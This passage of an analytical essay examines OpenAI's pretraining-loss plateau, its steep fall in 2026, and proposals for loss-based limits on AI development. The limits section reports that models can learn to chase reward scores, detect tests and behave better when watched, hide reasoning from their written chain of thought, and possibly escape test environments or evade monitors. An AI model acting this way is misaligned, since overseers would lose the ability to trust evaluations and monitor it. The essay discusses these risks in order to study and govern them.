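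OpenAI could therefore clearly have achieved a small reduction, selling models with a pretraining loss of about 0.88 throughout 2025 if customers had been willing to pay for them. It is much more doubtful that it could have repeated the drop of 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because its one known large run delivered less than half of that.

### Choice, ceiling or failure

GPT-4.5 and the steep fall in loss in 2026 rule out a physical limit near 0.90. The most likely main cause of the plateau is that OpenAI earned more by making models cheaper and teaching them to reason than by lowering pretraining loss. This explanation is about 70% likely. The strongest evidence for it is that OpenAI chose to build GPT-5 on a smaller model soon after GPT-4.5, and that reasoning brought large gains while the loss stayed almost constant. There is about a 20% chance that the main cause was expense, with the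 methods of 2024 making each further reduction so costly that OpenAI would have stopped even without reasoning models. The remaining 10% is the chance that the main cause was failed attempts to lower the loss. These percentages are judgements and were not calculated.

Rising costs were probably important even if they weren't the main cause. Without reasoning models to work on, OpenAI would presumably have trained more models like GPT-4.5. Its loss would have fallen slowly, probably not as fast as it did up to GPT-4, because costs were rising. The choice to work on reasoning models explains why the loss stayed flat instead of falling slowly.

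Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates, which would help settle the question. If OpenAI hardly increased its pretraining compute between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a flat loss is expected. If it used ten times as much on several runs and still got 0.90, the case for a ceiling or for failure becomes much stronger. A list of the large runs it cancelled would be equally useful.

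### Loss as a basis for shared limits

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to support a proposal to slow AI development at agreed points. Developers would set shared limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough, for example by finding a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's written chain of reasoning. He expects models to gain further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

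His main argument for loss is that it stays useful as models improve. GPT-4 had largely mastered the benchmarks used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, so those tests no longer show differences between new models. Loss still does, whether people or AI systems do the research. Limits on compute would be easier to check, but a developer with better methods can get the same model from less compute. For this reason, a METR evaluation group employee, speaking in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi, considers loss much better than compute.

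Kaplan supports publishing loss figures and wants to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, but he objects to a limit based on loss. The plateau is his best evidence. If the industry had agreed in 2024 not to go below a loss of 0.89, the agreement would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored higher on AECI. Kaplan concludes that loss indicates the least a model is likely to be able to do, not the most.

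Pachocki had already acknowledged this weakness and proposed using other measurements alongside loss. Kaplan's example therefore counts against a limit on loss alone, which Pachocki didn't advocate. The two still disagree about which measure should come first. Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from progress in pretraining and that post-training mostly reveals them. Kaplan's figures show how much post-training can add in practice, whether it creates abilities or only reveals them.

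Kaplan also warns that developers would look for ways to game a loss limit, an example of Goodhart's law. They might also keep their pretrained models small and rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be less safe because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase its score or pursue the wrong goals. IT之家 reports scores from Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, which fall as the pretrained models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The trend fits his warning, but he cautions that models have also become better at detecting tests, so a good score may partly reflect a model behaving better because it has detected one.

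Kaplan concedes part of Pachocki's case on monitoring. A stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning internally, without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.1 is also better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its chain of reasoning when told to. Kaplan still thinks developers can catch specific kinds of misconduct, such as escaping from a test environment, if they make their separate monitoring models more capable as the main models grow.

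He proposes combining three measurements instead of setting a single limit on loss. They are a score for ability after post-training (such as the Epoch Capabilities Index), direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would verify the results. He also favours a waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model to develop its successor.

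A score for ability would have shown the progress of 2024 and 2025 that loss did not. But developers can measure ability only after post-training, when the model already exists, and they have to replace benchmarks as models master them. They can measure loss during pretraining, and Kaplan himself calls it an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong the pretrained model will be. A developer that wanted to stop before building a dangerous model would need that forecast.

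## How quickly a neglected figure can improve again

OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed from 2023 to late 2025, then fell by roughly 0.15 in less than a year. The fall could mean that pretraining research had become much faster, or that OpenAI was applying several years of improvements at once, after spending those years on cheaper models and reasoning.

Improvements of this kind form an overhang, the advances or resources that a producer already has but hasn't yet used to improve the headline metric. A metric with a large overhang can improve very quickly for a while, even if research hasn't sped up.

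### A model of catching up

Suppose engineers improve a metric by 10 points a year, then switch to other work when it reaches 100. The metric stays at 100, but the frontier (the best value they could reach with current technology) keeps rising by 6 points a year, because some of their other work would help this metric too. After five years the frontier is at 130, so the overhang is 30 points.

The engineers then return and need two years to apply everything that has accumulated. Meanwhile they make new advances at the old rate of 10 points a year. During the catch-up, the metric therefore rises by

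g + (s × T) / k = 10 + (6 × 5) / 2 = 25 points a year

where g is the frontier's pace with full effort, s is its pace during the neglect, T is the number of years of neglect and k is the number of years the catch-up takes. The table compares this with a case in which there is no overhang but research has permanently sped up to 25 points a year.

| Years after effort returns | One-time catch-up | Lasting faster rate |
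|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 125 | 125 |
| 2 | 150 | 150 |
| 3 | 160 | 175 |
| 4 | 170 | 200 |

Nobody could tell the two apart from the metric alone until the third year. The slope during the catch-up is also a poor guide to the pace of research, because it depends on how fast the engineers apply old advances. If they applied them all in one year, the metric would rise 40 points that year.

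The old trend is a better comparison than the flat years. Two years after the engineers returned, the metric had caught up to 150, but it would have reached 170 if they had never left. The 20-point gap is the progress lost while the metric was neglected. A metric can rise above its old trend during catch-up only if the other work helped it more than direct effort would have.

A comment in the LessWrong discussion *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* applies similar reasoning to the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It attributes a recent acceleration to developers rapidly expanding reinforcement learning toward the scale of pretraining. If the acceleration stopped once reinforcement learning reached that scale, it would have moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

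### What speeds a recovery and what slows it

A neglected figure recovers faster when technology developed for another goal also helps the old one. American cars regained their power partly through the electronic controls that cleaned up their exhaust, and high megapixel counts returned to phones once pixel binning had removed most of their disadvantage in dim light. A company that has grown in the meantime can also put more money and equipment into the old goal than before. Shipping lines can raise speeds again without new technology or extra resources, because ships that have been sailing slowly still have the same engines.

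Room for improvement can also go unused indefinitely if nobody wants to pay for the result, as Boeing found with the Sonic Cruiser. Suppliers may also no longer be available. Boom Supersonic set out to develop its own engine after the established manufacturers declined to build one for its airliner.

The producer may also have forgotten how to do the work. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, estimated how fast this happens, using Lockheed's records of the labour that went into each L-1011 TriStar. Lockheed built 250 of these wide-bodied airliners between the late 1960s and the early 1980s. In the usual learning curve, labour per aircraft depends on the total number built so far, so it can only fall. At Lockheed it fell at first but rose again in the second half of the 1970s, after the company had cut production. Benkard therefore let experience fade:

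experience this month = δ × experience last month + last month's output

He estimated δ at about 0.96, so a factory that builds nothing loses about 4% of its experience in a month and 39% in a year. He also found that experience with one version of the aircraft carried over only partly to the next.

With this formula, a factory that builds four aircraft a month eventually reaches a steady stock of experience worth 100 aircraft, where it loses as much experience each month as it gains. If it then cuts output to one a month, the stock falls to 71 within a year. If each doubling of experience reduces the labour per aircraft by 20%, a figure often used for aircraft, the next one takes 12% more labour than those built just before the cut.

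AI developers probably forget more slowly than Lockheed did, since their code preserves much of what they learn. But large training runs are rare, and researchers often change companies. A developer that forgot at Lockheed's rate would have 38% of its experience left after two years without a large run.

### The steep fall in 2026

OpenAI gives only some of its 2026 losses as numbers. The other values in the table come from thezvi's reading of OpenAI's chart and from Microsoft's comparison of its own model with GPT-5.6 Sol.

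| Model | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (late 2025) | close to GPT-4's 0.91 |
| GPT-5.5 | close to GPT-4.5's 0.876 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0.82 |
| The model behind OpenAI's new results in mathematics | about 0.76 |

According to thezvi, the improvement began with GPT-5.3 and was very large by GPT-6.2, and an unreleased internal model has a lower loss still.

Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham, all of the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models, leaving out the internal model. The first line falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026. After that, the second falls by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

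The second line depends on at most six models, because at least seven of the 13 losses OpenAI published belong to models from before the break. Epoch AI's test for acceleration has to hold back some of the results, so it would have little data to use here. Two connected lines also can't represent a sudden drop, so they turn it into a steep slope. A one-time improvement of 0.12 that reached products over nine months would give a slope of 0.16 a year.

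GPT-5.5 only brought OpenAI back to the loss that GPT-4.5 had reached in February 2025, so that part of the fall was catch-up. OpenAI's lowest loss to date fell by 0.034 in the 23 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, or 0.018 a year. It then fell by 0.116 in about 19 months, or 0.073 a year, taking September 2026 as the date for 0.76. By this measure, progress became four times as fast instead of seven.

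OpenAI had progressed about that fast before. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, or at least 0.07 a year. If that pace had continued, loss would have reached about 0.67 by September 2026. Two models hardly establish a trend, but the latest figures are still well above 0.67, so catch-up alone could explain them.

### Two years of research at once

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, objects that METR's report omits an ordinary explanation based on public information. The break in the trend coincides with Spud, an OpenAI model from about March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. gw also considers it common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before that.

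In gw's account, OpenAI first fixed its pretraining problems, then applied two years of research by humans, and then used its spare compute for a few increasingly large runs. By outside estimates, a very large run takes three to four months. The five or six months that gw estimates between Spud and GPT-6.2 would be enough time for these runs, especially if they overlapped. gw calls this explanation the "null hypothesis to beat", without claiming that it is definitely what happened, and describes METR's main chart as "clickbaity".

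The account fits the timing well without assuming that research sped up. Its weakest part is the claim of two years of failure, since OpenAI completed GPT-4.5 in that period. But if gw is right about the failures, they contributed more to the plateau than the published losses suggest.

Magic, a small company that develops AI for programming, had similar trouble. Its first attempts to scale up pretraining "kept blowing up in a wide variety of ways", according to Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), and it had to fix many bugs before it could benefit from its research ideas. A developer that fixes such problems may see several years of improvements take effect at once.

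OpenAI's explanation largely agrees with gw's. The company attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only a smaller part to automation, but adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. It hasn't published a breakdown that would let anyone check this.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham also discuss what additional data would help. As with the plateau, each model's training compute would probably be the most useful, because it would separate the effects of larger runs from those of better methods. The runs' start dates would show how old the research behind each model was, and it would also help to know which models share a pretrained base.

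### Whether the frontier moved during the flat years

A research overhang can exist only if pretraining methods improved while OpenAI's loss was flat. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as they can on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that they cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold speedup in 82 steps. Nearly all of them came by March 2026.

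The contest began with a model of 124 million parameters. METR (2026) warns that training at this scale probably differs greatly from what matters above 100 billion parameters. The list of records also omits failed ideas.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effect of better data from that of better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public collection of training text and a published recipe for building and training a model, ranging from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The first collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Later ones drew on far more of the internet and used better filters, such as programs trained to predict which text would improve a model.

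They then trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, such as an old recipe with new text. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They couldn't use loss, because a model is better at predicting text that resembles the text it was trained on.

Better text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 over the six years, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined reduction of roughly 44 times, or about 1.9 times a year.

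These figures come from training runs of at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 59,000 times less than Chinchilla took. Patel and Han think the gain from data might be smaller in large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on the same text many times, which works less well than training once on a larger, lower-quality collection. The figure for recipes may be too low, because much research on models made larger runs possible without making small ones more efficient.

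Magic reports a much larger gain at a larger scale. It says it matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weights model, using about one-fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $500,000. It then used about ten times as much compute and outperformed every publicly available base model on its tests, which measure bits per byte on private code, recent research papers and solutions to math problems. The company attributes the gain to dozens of changes since late 2024.

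Nobody outside Magic has confirmed this result. The company Fireworks checked the rival models' scores, but not Magic's own. The advantage also varies widely between tests and between rivals. For solutions to mathematics problems, it is 127-fold over DeepSeek V4 Pro but 15-fold over Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Magic gave less priority to facts about local news, sports and well-known people, so part of its advantage on code and research may reflect a trade-off rather than an overall improvement. In all three main tests, the last increase in compute lowered the error by less than half as much as the one before, so the advantage may not continue at the same rate in larger models.

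The speedrun, Patel and Han's experiment and Magic's report all have serious limits, but different ones, and all three suggest that methods improved steadily while OpenAI's loss was flat. OpenAI may not have had all of these methods, but it probably had others that the public didn't know about.

### Larger computers and larger models

Compute can accumulate the way research does. In 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had begun the year with about 500,000 AI chips, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. To continue the trend of earlier GPT models, GPT-5 would have needed a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which would have taken at least 200,000 chips and probably more. Josh You said that tying up around half the company's chips for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Epoch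 AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to return to larger pretraining runs.

If OpenAI's supply of chips then grew fourfold, a run on 200,000 chips would take up 10% of its chips instead of 40%. Even if the company had bought all the new chips to serve its customers, it could now spare enough of them for a large run.

The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a rough idea of whether research and compute together could explain the whole fall. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by efficiency gains. How much more of it OpenAI needed to lower its loss from 0.90 to 0.76 depends on the loss floor, which nobody knows.

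| Assumed floor | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 11 times |
| 0.60 | 34 times |
| 0.65 | 101 times |

Two years of progress at the rate Patel and Han found would make training 3.5 times as efficient. Combined with ten times as much actual compute, that gives a factor of 35, which is enough to explain the entire fall if the floor is 0.60 or lower. With a floor of 0.65, OpenAI would have needed nearly 30 times as much compute, or better methods than Patel and Han's public recipes. The exponent comes from different text and models, so this calculation shows only that catch-up is a plausible explanation.

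Some of the fall also reflects a decision to sell larger models. OpenAI's Ted Sanders, quoted in Willison (2026), says size explains much of the performance difference between the company's models. He lists them from smallest to largest as Luna, Terra, Sol and Astra. If GPT-5.6 Sol has a loss of 0.82 and an Astra model has 0.76, part of that gap is movement along the frontier, since Astra users pay more per token.

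Other developers also released stronger base models in 2026. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base roughly matched GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's own test text. Magic says published results indicate that the Chinese model Kimi K3 is 2.5 times as compute-efficient as its predecessor, Kimi K2, and that Meta's Muse Spark is 3.3 times as compute-efficient as K2. Kaplan's chart shows that the loss of Anthropic's models has also fallen over time. Microsoft's result in particular suggests that OpenAI's progress up to GPT-5.6 Sol didn't depend on a breakthrough that only OpenAI had.

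### How much AI contributed

If AI systems are now doing a large share of pretraining research, the faster rate could last or increase. OpenAI thinks fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come in rapid succession as soon as 2027, as new results in mathematics did once OpenAI's models were strong enough. Many past improvements in training data would also have been well suited to automated researchers. Patel and Han cite AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that such researchers could simply train models on different data and compare the results.

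AI can hardly explain how the fall began, however. If Spud was ready in March 2026 and took three or four months to train, OpenAI must have settled on most of its methods by the end of 2025. AI systems then weren't much use for such work without help. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on the NanoGPT record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, according to The Decoder, and the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%. People spend roughly $2,500 on each 1% speed-up, though METR considers that figure very uncertain.

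Those models worked alone on a problem that people had already optimised heavily, so researchers who use AI as an assistant may gain much more. METR (2026) cites self-reported estimates that AI makes researchers about two or four times as productive, but both source reports include strong cautions. At OpenAI, experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. The figure rose along with use of Codex, the company's programming agent, but available compute had also grown considerably.

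METR's study of Anthropic, for which it had access to internal data, provides stronger evidence that AI speeds up progress. According to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the abilities of Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

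The scores of Anthropic's public models also fit a single jump when the company introduced the larger Mythos models, with no change in the rate of progress. thezvi argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that they fit quite well to a substantial jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. In the overhang model, that is a catch-up followed by a faster rate. But these scores measure ability after post-training, so they don't show whether pretraining loss is falling faster.

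Catch-up probably explains most of the fall in OpenAI's loss up to GPT-5.6 Sol. For later models, there is too little evidence to say how much of the fall was due to AI.

### What future losses would show

The 2027 figures should help distinguish a one-time catch-up from a new rate of improvement. The next table starts from OpenAI's lowest loss of 0.76 in September 2026 and projects it to September 2027. The first column of losses assumes the same drop in loss each year. The second assumes that loss closes the same share of its remaining distance to a floor of 0.60 each year.

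| Pace after September 2026 | Straight line | Floor of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Average since GPT-4 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Slowest likely pace between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| METR's line since February 2026 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The first two rows assume that the catch-up has ended. They use a faster rate than the 0.022 a year METR found for the flat years, because a developer that has gone back to pretraining should make faster progress than one that neglects it. If OpenAI's loss is still 0.70 or higher in September 2027, the steep fall was probably temporary. A loss of 0.66 or lower would suggest a new rate. Values in between would be hard to interpret without knowing the floor.

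An earlier sign would be when loss reaches 0.70. OpenAI would reach that level between February and April 2027 at the recent pace, or in the summer at the earliest if the catch-up is over.

One more large drop wouldn't settle whether research has sped up, since OpenAI may have more unused compute or may train a larger model. The best evidence would be the compute needed to reach a fixed loss, such as 0.80. If that amount keeps falling by a factor of about two a year, methods are improving at roughly the old rate, even if the curve of released models looks steep. A fall by a factor of five or ten each year for several years would mean that research has sped up.

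A flat loss in 2027 would also be ambiguous. If developers adopt the shared limits Pachocki proposes, loss could stop falling at an agreed value while the frontier continues to move, and a new overhang would build up.
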